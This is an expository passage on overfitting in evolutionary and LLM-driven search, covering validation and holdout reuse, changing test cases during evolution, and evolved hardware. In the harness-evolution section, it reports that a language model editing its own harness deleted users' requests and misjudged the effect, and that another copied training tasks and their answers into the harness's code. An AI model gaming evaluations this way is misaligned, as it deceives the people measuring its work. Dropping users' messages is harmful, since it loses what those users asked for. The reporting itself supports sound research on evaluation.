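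Igel demonstrated all this on an artificial problem where he could calculate the true error exactly. Each case belonged to one of two classes and had 500 features, each less informative than the one before. A candidate was a list of features to use. A simple classifier using those features learned from 1,000 training cases, and its error on 1,000 evaluation cases gave the fitness. The final set had only 100 cases. Each run produced 100 candidates per generation for 500 generations, and Igel repeated the experiment 100 times.

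The measured error of the fittest candidate never rose, but its true error fell and then rose. From about generation 50 to 100 onwards, using the final set to choose among the generation winners gave better results than keeping the fittest candidate. Using the final set to choose among all the candidates created was much worse than choosing by fitness early in the run, and about as bad later on. Cross-validation delayed the overfitting but did not remove it.

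The shortlist probably helped by excluding most of the weaker classifiers that could look perfect by chance. A classifier that uses a random half of the features has a true error of about 4%, which gives it a 1.7% chance of making no mistakes on 100 cases. Among several thousand such classifiers, dozens will look perfect. The generation winners have already done well on 1,000 other cases, so few of them have an error that high.

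Igel also ran the search with new evaluation cases in every generation. This eliminated overfitting, and keeping the fittest candidate then worked better than choosing one on the final set. Choosing on a small final set can therefore give a worse result if the search scores are already reliable.

He also warns that if one algorithm generalises better than another after running for fewer generations, the shorter run may be the reason.

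### Half the data for the choice

Žegklitz and Pošík (2015), in *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, compared nine ways of using the same data. They ran each method 96 times on each of six datasets, with 70% of the cases available to the search and 30% kept for the final test. The table shows median errors for three of the methods. The baseline used all the available cases for both fitness and the final choice. *Backwarding* used half of them for fitness and the other half to choose the best candidate seen during the run. *Random sampling* based fitness on a single case, chosen at random each generation, and used all the available cases for the final choice.

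| Dataset | Baseline, training error | Baseline, test error | Backwarding, test error | Random sampling, test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Spirals | 0.321 | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.325 |
| Cluster in Cluster | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.319 |
| Halfkernel | 0.175 | 0.188 | 0.246 | 0.267 |
| Sphere | 5.127 | 5.141 | 5.125 | 5.253 |
| Forest Fires | 0.000 | 2.134 | 2.720 | 6.980 |
| Breast cancer | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.310 |

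(Sphere and Forest Fires require a numerical prediction, so their errors are on a different scale. The other four are classification tasks.)

The baseline was the best method, or level with the best, on all six datasets. Backwarding was significantly worse on Cluster in Cluster and Halfkernel and no different on the other four. Single-case sampling was worse on every dataset except Two Spirals. The study also included two gentler forms of sampling, and versions of all three sampling methods that kept back half the data for choosing the final solution. Keeping back the data significantly improved results in only one of 18 comparisons and made no significant difference in the rest. The ninth method penalised candidates whose errors differed between the two halves of the data, and was worse than the baseline on four datasets.

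These results are weaker evidence against validation than they look. On five of the datasets, the baseline's training and test errors are close, so there was little overfitting to prevent. The evolved formulas were also small, with median sizes of roughly 5 to 12 symbols, which limits how much of the training data they could memorise.

Backwarding also changes two things at once, because it searches on half the data and chooses the final formula differently. On Cluster in Cluster, its final formulas had a median error of 0.095 on the data available to the search, compared with 0.054 for the baseline. They were worse on unseen data as well, which suggests that the smaller search set caused the difference. A fairer test of the selection rule alone would apply both rules to the same runs, as Michailidis and colleagues did.

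The Forest Fires result is harder to dismiss, because the baseline overfitted badly on that dataset and keeping back half the data still didn't help. That half contained only about 180 cases, and Žegklitz and Pošík tried no other split.

### The cost of choosing

How many validation cases does a choice need? Suppose that someone fixes $K$ finalists and then scores each of them, between 0 and 1, on the same $n$ fresh cases. For a single finalist, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the average score missing the true value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of $K$ finalists misses by that much is at most $K$ times as large. Setting $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = 0.05$ gives

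$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40K)}{2n}}.$$

With 95% confidence, all $K$ estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

| Finalists | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The finalist with the best validation score is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the truly best finalist, or about 0.13 for 100 finalists and 1,000 cases. This is a worst-case bound, and comparing candidates on the same cases is usually more precise.

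Increasing the number of finalists from 100 to 10,000 widens the margin by only a quarter, whereas halving the margin takes four times as many cases. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) derives the same logarithmic dependence on $k$ for a method in which a language model writes $k$ programs from training data and a validation set is used to pick one. The model can be unreliable as long as it writes at least one good program.

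In Igel's experiment, cutting the 50,000 candidates to at most 500 generation winners narrows the margin only from 0.27 to 0.22. The shortlist probably helped more because its candidates were good than because there were few of them.

Agent benchmarks can be much smaller. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used 10 tasks to choose among the harnesses from five rounds. With one attempt per task, the margin is 0.51, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

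### When validation results return to the search

The formula assumes that the finalists were fixed before anyone saw their validation scores. If those scores influence which candidates the search generates next, the validation cases are being used as search cases.

In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent revised its method based on its prediction errors on six models. Over 34 attempts, the validation error on these models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

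Counting shows what feedback does to the bound. Suppose the search learns only whether each candidate passed validation. The second candidate depends on the first answer, so there are two possible second candidates, then four possible third candidates, and so on. A run of 100 rounds tests 100 candidates out of roughly $2^{100}$ that it might have tested. The bound has to cover all of them, because the answers that determine which ones appear depend on the validation cases. With 1,000 cases, the margin grows from 0.06 to 0.19. If the search receives a score with 256 possible values instead of a yes or no, the margin is 0.53. (Gallego's bound for searches over kernels rests on the same kind of counting.)

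Those margins are upper limits, but reusing a holdout set can give misleading scores even with plenty of data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new cases. They kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets, built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in training, and scored it on the same holdout, where it appeared to be more than 63% accurate.

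### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout that lets someone consult the same holdout set many times. The searcher can use the training set freely but never sees the holdout. The procedure has a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget $B$. For each candidate it does the following:

1. It calculates the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
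2. It compares the difference between the two with the threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average. The searcher learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average plus noise and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

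The noise makes the answers nearly independent of any single holdout case, a property known as differential privacy. The searcher therefore learns almost nothing about individual cases and can't fit their peculiarities.

The user chooses an accuracy $\tau$ and a confidence level. If the holdout is large enough, every answer is guaranteed to be within $\tau$ of the truth with that confidence, as long as fewer than $B$ candidates have had a training score more than $\tau/2$ from the truth. The number of questions can be enormous, because the required number of holdout cases grows only slowly with it. The requirement grows faster with the number of candidates that overfit.

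Taken literally, the theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout cases for 100 questions, with an accuracy of 0.1, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget of 1. For 100 fixed finalists, the earlier formula requires about 415. Dwork and colleagues don't intend people to use the theorem's settings directly. In the experiment with random labels, they used looser settings and 10,000 cases, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63%. When they gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label, the search could still find a good classifier.

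Evolutionary search seems poorly suited to this budget, because children inherit much of their parent's case-specific fit. Once a lineage has a gap larger than the threshold, nearly every descendant uses another unit of the budget. Subtracting the last known gap from each new search score before the comparison might help, since only a change in the gap would then use any budget. The theorem would still apply, because it holds for any method of producing the first estimate.

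### Reporting only clear improvements

A simpler rule comes from machine-learning competitions, in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes reporting a new score only if it beats the best reported score by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. If the margin is 0.02 and the best reported score is 0.70, submissions that score 0.69 and 0.71 are both reported as 0.70, and one that scores 0.74 is reported as 0.74.

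This works because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.02 at most 50 times. The answers therefore reveal little about the hidden cases, however many submissions there are. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score shrinks roughly as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ cases. This is slower than the square-root rate in the finalist bound, but it holds even when every submission depends on earlier answers. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not every candidate's score.

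In a second version, which needs no preset margin, a new submission must beat the best one by at least one standard error of the difference between them. For example, if the two get different results on 80 of 400 cases, the improvement must be at least about 2.2 percentage points. Smaller real improvements go unreported, and an equally good candidate still passes by luck about 15% of the time.

Blum and Hardt tested this version against an attack that submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 cases gave the vote a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's error stayed small. When they used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the top of the ranking barely changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the rule does little harm but doesn't show that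 it helps. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack that exploits the scores the Ladder releases, and proposes adding randomness to them.

It is hard to find evolutionary systems from 2025 and 2026 that use Thresholdout or the Ladder by name, but some have related rules. *Rethinking LLM-Driven Heuristic Design* (2026) describes a search that accepts a new heuristic if it beats its parent by a set margin, or is about as good and clearly more efficient. The comparison apparently uses the search cases, so the rule filters out small chance improvements but doesn't protect a separate holdout. A later section covers similar thresholds for harnesses. *EliteTable* (2026), a search over control programs, avoids holdout feedback altogether by storing each generation's winner and running the held-out episodes only after the search has ended.

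### Does holding cases back starve the search?

The search can't learn from any case in the validation set. Igel acknowledges this drawback and calls the best split an open question. The objection to holding out cases is strongest when they are scarce and the search would have overfitted little anyway.

If there are 40 tasks and candidates solve about 60% of them, a score on all 40 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Reserving 20 tasks for validation raises the standard error of the scores used in the search to 11 points, and the finalist bound for choosing among 10 candidates on the 20 validation tasks is 0.39. The split therefore makes the search less reliable while the final choice still depends mostly on luck.

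A separate validation set also helps little if the search score already ranks candidates well. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) reports 611 comparisons between the first valid program of a run and the final one. The median improvement was 3.21 points on the data that guided the search and 2.95 on the official test data. A separate validation set could have recovered little of that difference.

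The most direct evidence from a large recent system is mixed. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for 30 machine-learning competitions. They used 80% of the labelled data to train the programs, 10% to compute fitness during the search and 10% to choose the final program. The agents that wrote the programs saw only the fitness score, not the labels used to compute it. Choosing the final program on the unseen data instead of the search data made only a marginal difference, and performance kept improving for 72 hours with either method.

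Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier systems declined in long runs because of noisy and inconsistent evaluation rather than memorising. The agents in those systems reported their own scores, often on a new split of the data each time. Fixed splits, hidden labels and outside scoring together added 13.0 percentile points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. The separate final set contributed little of this gain. Some good programs were still not chosen, since choosing by the actual test results would have added about 4 more points at 24 hours.

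The system held back a fifth of the data and still competed with others that used all of it. The loss of training data can also be temporary when the candidates are programs that train models. A user can rerun the chosen program on all the labelled data, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not do this. An evolved formula has no training program to rerun, but its user can repeat the whole search on all the data with the settings that did best in validation. Where a simulator or generator can easily supply new cases, holding data back is hardly a problem.

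When there are too few cases for a validation set, it can make sense to keep the candidate with the best search score or to stop the search early. Igel considers early stopping an alternative that saves resources, although the right moment to stop differs between problems. Both options still require a separate test set.

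## Changing the test cases during evolution

A designer can change the cases used to compute fitness during the search, rather than using unseen cases only for the final choice. In the simplest version, the search draws a new random subset of cases at the start of each generation, scores every candidate on it, and then selects parents.

The method began partly as a way to save time, since scoring on 10 of 100 cases takes a tenth as long. Langdon and Harman (2013), in *Using Genetic Programming to Model Software*, mention that Langdon had earlier used random subsets to reduce testing and found that they also helped generalisation.

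### Pools and generators

The new cases can come from a fixed pool or from a generator that keeps producing unused cases. The two sources have very different effects on memorising.

In the search for x² + x, the pool had four cases. If each generation uses two of them, the stored table of four answers still gets full marks every time. Even with a larger pool of 100 cases, if each of 200 generations uses 10, each case comes up about 20 times, which gives the search plenty of opportunity to fit it.

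If a generator draws whole numbers from −10 to 10, the same table gives the right answer in only 24% of cases on average. A candidate's case-specific fit $E$ then behaves like the fresh noise in the earlier model, which is why new evaluation cases eliminated overfitting in Igel's experiment.

Generating new test cases during evolution requires a way to score solutions on them. This is easy for a walking robot or a packing problem, where the result can be measured directly, but impossible for a table of drug measurements, where each new case requires another laboratory test.

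### Why random subsets can change the winner

Testing candidates on random subsets does more than add noise, even though a candidate's expected score on a random subset equals its average over the whole pool. Selection acts on the actual scores in each generation, and its effects multiply over generations.

A specialist candidate that scores 1.0 on seven cases in a pool of ten and 0.1 on the other three averages 0.73. If fitness is the average over the pool, selection favours this specialist over a generalist that scores 0.65 on all ten cases.

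Now let the whole population face one random case per generation, and let each candidate's number of children be proportional to its score. If $R_t$ is the number of specialists divided by the number of generalists in generation $t$, and $c_t$ is the case drawn, then

$$R_{t+1} = R_t \cdot \frac{s(\text{specialist}, c_t)}{s(\text{generalist}, c_t)}.$$

The ratio of specialists to generalists grows by a factor of 1.54 on each of the seven good cases and shrinks by a factor of 6.5 on each of the three bad ones. Growth over many generations depends on the product of the scores, so it follows their geometric mean, which is $1.0^{0.7} \times 0.1^{0.3} \approx 0.50$ for the specialist and 0.65 for the generalist. If the two start in equal numbers, there are about 7 specialists for every 100 generalists after ten generations with seven good cases and three bad ones.

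The expected ratio still rises by 12% per generation, as the averages imply. A few very lucky runs account for that rise, while in a typical run the specialists die out.

The effect depends heavily on the subset's size. The table shows the specialist's long-run growth figure when each generation uses several different cases from the ten. The generalist's is always 0.65.

| Cases per generation | Specialist |
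| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.73 |

With two cases the specialist and the generalist are almost level, and with three the specialist wins again.

The argument also requires that children inherit their parents' scores on every case, that the population is large enough for chance in reproduction to hardly matter, and that the whole population is tested on the same case in each generation. If each candidate drew its own case, about 70% of the specialists would score 1.0 in any generation and 30% would score 0.1, so the specialists as a group would grow in line with their average score of 0.73.

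Reproduction must also be proportional to the score. *Truncation selection*, which keeps a fixed share of the top scorers, depends only on their ranking. Suppose that half the population are specialists and the search keeps the top half. If the first case drawn is one of the seven good ones, which has a probability of 70%, the search eliminates every generalist in a single generation. The specialist wins by 0.35 on the good cases and loses by 0.55 on the bad ones, but these margins have no effect. Selection by rank on single cases tends to favour the candidate that wins on the most cases, here the specialist.

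The specialist is the better candidate if the ten cases represent the situations that matter and the user cares about average performance. The geometric mean is useful when a very bad result on any case would do serious harm, or when the specialist's high scores on the seven cases come from peculiarities that won't recur.

### What random subsets do to memorised patches

Many genetic programming systems use tournament selection, which depends only on rank, so the geometric mean can't explain their results. A more likely explanation is how often selection rewards each kind of change.

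A formula may contain a patch that corrects one case in a pool of 100. If fitness is the average over all the cases, the patch raises the score in every generation. If each generation uses one random case, the patch helps in about one generation in 100, and in the other 99 a mutation can destroy it without lowering the candidate's fitness. A change that helps on most cases raises fitness in most generations. Tournament selection only compares which candidate scores higher, so a large improvement on the one case doesn't make up for how rarely that case is used.

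This process also removes corrections that apply to rare but important cases, and it can slow learning in general.

### Comparisons in genetic programming

In *Methods for Evolving Robust Programs* (2003), Panait and Luke compared six ways of choosing test cases on four standard problems, with 50 runs of each combination. One problem was the Santa Fe ant trail, with the ant starting from any square and facing in any direction, which gives 4,096 possible cases instead of the original one. The other problems were fitting the formula x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, evolving a multiplexer (a logic circuit that uses three of its inputs to select one of eight others), and determining whether four bits contain an even number of ones.

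The table shows how four of the six methods rank among all six by their error on new random samples of cases, with 1 as the best. In the "weighted" method, all candidates share a new sample each generation, and a case counts for more if few candidates do well on it. A later section covers the other two methods, which choose cases adversarially.

| Problem | Cases in a sample | Fixed sample | New sample per generation | New sample per candidate | Weighted |
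| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | 20 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Multiplexer | 16 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ant trail | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Four bits | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Methods with neighbouring ranks often don't differ significantly. The fixed sample was never in the best group, so Panait and Luke advise against it as a first choice when generalisation matters. But a new shared sample beat the fixed one on only three of the four problems, and no method was best on every problem.

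They point out that a constantly changing sample can leave a search without a consistent direction for improvement. Drawing a separate sample for each candidate also means that a good candidate may lose to a worse one that happened to get easier cases. Even so, separate samples gave the best result on the multiplexer.

Changing the cases used during evolution did not prevent overfitting in the choice of the final program. In each run, the final program was chosen from the winners of each generation using a separate set of cases. On the ant trail, the final programs did significantly worse on new cases than on this separate set, both with the two resampling methods and with the fixed sample.

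Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues (2012) studied training on random subsets of real data in *Random Sampling Technique for Overfitting Control in Genetic Programming*. Gonçalves and Silva (2013) review that study and others in *Balancing Learning and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*. They report that earlier searches had used between 10% and 50% of the data at a time, and that training on even a single case could reduce overfitting if the case changed every generation.

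In their own experiments, Gonçalves and Silva evolved formulas that use descriptions of a drug's molecules to predict its toxicity, how much of it binds to proteins in the blood, or how much of an oral dose reaches the bloodstream. They made half of each dataset available to the search and kept the other half for testing. They ran each method for 200 generations on the same 30 random divisions of the data. The table compares each method's test error with that of a search that used all the training cases in every generation.

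| Cases per generation | Toxicity | Protein binding | Oral dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always one | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| One and all, alternating | Better | Better | Better |
| One with probability 50% or 75%, otherwise all | Better | Better | Better |
| One with probability 25% or 95%, otherwise all | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| One with probability 5%, otherwise all | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

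Using only one case also avoided overfitting on the oral-dose data, but the search learned slowly and its formulas were no better on unseen drugs. Adding generations that used all the cases sped up learning and still reduced overfitting. The two kinds of generation had to be fairly evenly balanced. Using single cases only occasionally, at regular intervals, brought no benefit, and two such settings significantly increased the test error on the oral-dose data.

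Searches with many single-case generations also produced smaller formulas, so the benefit may come partly from simplicity. In *Efficient approaches to interleaved sampling of training data for symbolic regression*, Azad, Medernach and Ryan (2014) proposed replacing the single-case generations with random search or with generations that only minimise formula size. Neither replacement uses information from any case. If they generalise as well as single-case generations, the benefit of single cases comes from interrupting selection on the full set.

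These results seem to conflict with the study by Žegklitz and Pošík, in which single-case sampling did worse than using all the data on five of six datasets. The drug data gave the search far more scope to overfit. The toxicity search had 117 training cases and the protein-binding search had about 65, with 626 descriptors per case in both. But single-case sampling also did much worse on Forest Fires, the one dataset where Žegklitz and Pošík's search overfitted badly, so heavy overfitting does not guarantee that the method helps.

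### Losing good candidates to unlucky draws

Smaller subsets make selection less reliable. Suppose one candidate solves 5 percentage points more of the pool than another, and the two get different results on a quarter of the cases. If $n$ cases are drawn at random, the chance that the better candidate gets the lower score is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.05\sqrt n}{0.5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.5 is the standard deviation of the difference on one case. This is 38% with 10 cases, 16% with 100 and less than 0.1% with 1,000. A lineage that has to win such a comparison in ten successive generations has about a 1% chance of surviving with 10 cases each time.

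Testing all candidates on the same cases reduces this noise when some cases are much harder than others. If case difficulty shifts all scores with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each candidate's own reaction to a case adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two candidates' mean scores on 10 shared cases has a standard error of 0.045, compared with 0.14 if each candidate gets its own 10 cases.

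A search can limit the damage by keeping several lineages, by retesting survivors on other cases, or by including generations that use the full set, as Gonçalves and Silva did. The last generation's winner may also have won because its subset happened to suit it, so the final choice should use more cases than a single subset contains. Selection can also use individual cases in turn instead of their average, as in down-sampled lexicase selection, which a later section covers.

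### Keeping the cases that heuristics solve well

Some recent searches driven by language models change their test cases by design. *DHEvo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) evolves *diving heuristics* for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These heuristics are rules that start from a solution with fractional values and round the variables one at a time. Each test case is a problem instance.

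DHEvo starts with randomly sampled instances and evolves heuristics separately for each one. It then pairs each instance with its best heuristic and starts the next round from the highest-scoring pairs, which drops the hardest instances. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the remaining instances are more typical of their class, and that averaging over all the instances lets unusual ones dominate the search.

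They used 50 instances for most problem classes and tested the resulting heuristics on 100 others from the same class. The score is the gap between the solution found and the best possible one, so lower is better. DHEvo had a smaller average gap than the four other searches driven by language models on three of the four classes. For choosing bids in combinatorial auctions, its gap was 1.92, against 2.50 for the next best of these searches. On the fourth class, finding independent sets in graphs, an existing system called EoH scored 0.92 and DHEvo 1.12. On set covering, DHEvo scored 9.74, far better than the other evolved heuristics, but a neural network scored 3.58 and a rule designed by people 8.13.

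An ablation on validation instances gives a better idea of what selecting instances contributes. In the rows without selection, fitness was the average over all search instances.

| Search | Auctions | Facility location | Set covering | Independent sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DHEvo | 2.15 | 0.83 | 9.74 | 1.01 |
| DHEvo without selection of instances | 2.33 | 0.93 | 10.8 | 1.23 |
| EoH with selection of instances | 2.90 | 0.84 | 18.31 | 1.07 |
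| EoH | 4.38 | 1.96 | 26.14 | 1.36 |

Selecting instances helped in all eight comparisons. The improvement was large for EoH but modest for DHEvo, and it could be partly due to variation between runs. None of these tests used a new class of problem. Dropping difficult instances is also risky for anyone who needs the heuristic to work on them, and an average over 100 instances can hide a few severe failures.

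### Evolving across several problem types

Testing on new instances of the same problem class can reveal only some kinds of narrowness. In *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evolved heuristics on several types of problem and tested them on others. Their method, MECo, covers two families of problems, planning delivery routes and scheduling factory jobs.

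Each family has four optional constraints. In delivery, for example, customers may require visits within certain hours, or vehicles may not have to return to the depot. The search used four source problems with one constraint each. The test included 12 unseen problem types, which had either no optional constraints or two to four of them.

MECo starts with a separate population for each source problem. It then combines populations whose heuristics already do fairly well on each other's problems. For example, a population for deliveries with both time windows and open routes starts with the best heuristics from two source populations, and MECo scores its new candidates on both sets of cases. Fitness therefore covers a broader mix of cases as the search goes on, although the cases never change. At the end, MECo picks four heuristics that complement one another across combinations of source problems.

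Xie and colleagues gave MECo and eight other automated design methods the same four source problems and a budget of 2,000 new heuristics. The search cases had 50 customers or factory operations, and the test cases had 100. On the unseen problem types, averaged over three runs, MECo's routes had an objective value of 22.11, about 2% better than the 22.55 achieved by the best of the other methods. Its schedules took 1,474.4 units of time, about 0.9% less than the best alternative's 1,487.3.

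The routing improvement is uncertain because it is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. The scheduling evidence is stronger. In a larger check with ten runs per method, adding MECo's framework to two existing searches gave significantly better schedules on both source and unseen problems.

On routing, adding the framework to one of those searches, ReEvo, improved the objective value on source problems from 22.41 to 21.17 but barely changed it on unseen types, from 23.46 to 23.43. A large gain on several source problems can therefore fail to transfer. The result for each unseen type comes from whichever of the four heuristics did best on the test cases. Every method had this advantage, but a user would have to run all four heuristics to get it.

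### Mixing benchmarks when the proposer reads the cases

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* evolved agent harnesses over five rounds of 60 tasks each, with no task used twice. Each round drew 12 tasks from each of five benchmarks, which covered terminal work, software repair, customer service for a bank, questions about financial documents, and requests in a simulated phone environment.

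The same language model solved the tasks, read the records and edited its own harness. The loop accepted any edited harness that ran correctly, without comparing its score with the old one's. The changing tasks therefore influenced what the model proposed but not which version survived, so the argument from geometric means doesn't apply.

The table shows the average change on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks, compared with the starting harness.

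| Model | Change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | +5.26 | 1.4 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (three runs) | +4.95 | 1.5 to 8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.93 | −2.0 to 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.23 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna made a harmful edit to the harness even though the tasks were varied. To keep long conversations within the model's input limit, it added code that deleted earlier messages, including users' requests. Tasks then took longer because the model had lost information it needed. Luna wrongly attributed the extra time to pointless repetition and made the harness delete even more.

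The harness evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol scored an average of 12.47 points higher than the starting harness on five benchmarks that the search had never used. Most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching a large document collection, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The starting harness often failed there because it passed enormous search results to the model, a general defect that the evolved harness fixed by shortening them. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.58 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

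An exploratory experiment varied the number of task runs that GPT-5.6 Sol read before each edit. Each search ran the 60 training tasks from one benchmark twice, for a total of 120 task runs. The table shows success rates in percent. GAIA2 is the simulated phone environment.

| Task runs per edit | Edits | GAIA2, training | GAIA2, held out | Terminal-Bench, training | Terminal-Bench, held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
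| Starting harness | 0 | 31.7 | 44.0 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| 12 | 10 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 86.7 | 81.6 |
| 24 | 5 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 88.3 | 83.9 |
| 60 | 2 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 86.7 | 79.3 |
| 120 | 1 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 85.0 | 88.5 |

On GAIA2, the search with the smallest batches gained the most on training tasks, 23 points, but only 3 points on held-out tasks. It had copied the text and answers of training tasks into the harness's code. A search with 24 task runs per edit gained 10 points on held-out tasks. This pattern did not appear on Terminal-Bench. Almost all of these figures come from a single search each, so they are only suggestive.

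The GAIA2 result is nearly the opposite of the one for genetic programming, where very small subsets reduced overfitting. This is probably because the proposer reads the cases and can write rules for them, as in the GPU kernel searches. In genetic programming, later generations can discard a change that helps on only a few cases. The GAIA2 loop has no selection step, so such a rule stays unless a later edit removes it. A larger and more varied batch makes it easier for this kind of proposer to see which failures are common.

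### Keeping rare cases in view

If a kind of case makes up 1% of the pool and the search draws one case per generation, that kind comes up about once in 100 generations. In between, a candidate can lose the ability to handle it without losing any fitness.

One remedy is to sample each kind of test case separately. Langdon and Harman did this when evolving predictors of the output of BLAST, a program that looks up DNA sequences. For one predictor, they sorted 2,357 training sequences into 13 groups by the quality of the match BLAST had found. Each generation used 35 sequences from every group except one, which contained only 11 sequences and was used in full. Drawing the same total number of sequences uniformly from the whole training set would have missed that group completely in about 11% of generations.

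Within each large group, the search used the sequences in random order and avoided repeats until too few unused ones were left. But sampling each group equally makes rare cases repeat more often. Another predictor had to recognise sequences that occur several times in the human genome. There were only 324 examples of these and 2,033 others, and each generation used 300 from each group. Each generation therefore used almost all the rare examples, which made them easier to memorise. Equal sampling also gives rare cases more weight than they have in practice, so Langdon and Harman tested the predictors on data drawn uniformly.

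A single edit can make an evolving harness lose a skill. After the five rounds on mixed benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness went through two more rounds on a new benchmark. Each round included 40 new tasks and, to prevent forgetting, 20 old ones that earlier harnesses had solved. In the last round, the model added a rule that ended a task as soon as the agent had sent the user a message.

GAIA2 has five categories of task, and one of them requires the agent to keep working after such a message. The harness solved 8 of the 20 held-out tasks in that category before the two extra rounds and none afterwards. The last round had rerun only four GAIA2 tasks, none from that category. With five equally common categories, four random tasks miss any particular one 41% of the time. Choosing the old tasks by category would reduce this risk. The rule was also added in the last edit, so there was no later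 batch to reveal the damage. Rerunning a wider set of old tasks before accepting the final harness could have caught it.

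## Varying the simulated or natural environment

Random subsets and mixed benchmarks vary the cases a candidate is tested on. A designer can also vary the test conditions, such as the temperature of a chip or the friction of a simulated floor. These conditions are easy to overlook because they often stay constant without anyone deciding that they should. A candidate can then come to rely on them, and testing it on new cases under the same conditions won't reveal this reliance.

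### A circuit that relied on its chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells that software can configure and connect. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. A computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the candidate by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.

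Thompson provided no clock and no external timing components. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but the circuit had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times as long. After 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each, the best circuit appeared to distinguish them perfectly.

Only 32 of the 100 cells contributed to the result. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. In later work, neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate components could do the task, and the source of the circuit's timing remained partly unexplained.

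The circuit generalised in some respects. Although it evolved with only two input frequencies, it gave a steady 0 volts for frequencies up to about 1.6 kHz and a steady 5 volts from about 4.5 kHz upwards. It also worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the chip had gone through during the experiment. At 43.0°C and 23.5°C, both outside that range, the output flickered for one of the tones.

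When Thompson loaded the final population of circuits into another region of the same chip, the one that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The 1996 experiments used only one chip, but in later tests performance also fell on another chip of the same model.

So the circuit tolerated the temperatures it had been exposed to by accident, but not a change from the one location where it had evolved. This isn't a controlled comparison, since a new location may be a bigger change than a few degrees.

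The same circuit can run at different speeds on nominally identical chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four modern chips of the same model in the same room. The frequencies ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. An evolved circuit that used a chip's internal delays to keep time would have to tolerate differences of that size.

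### Scoring on several chips

As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Suppose one circuit scores 1.0 on a particular chip and 0.5 on any other, while a second scores 0.9 on every chip. Selection on that chip alone favours the first circuit, but selection on the average over that chip and four others favours the second, by 0.9 to 0.6.

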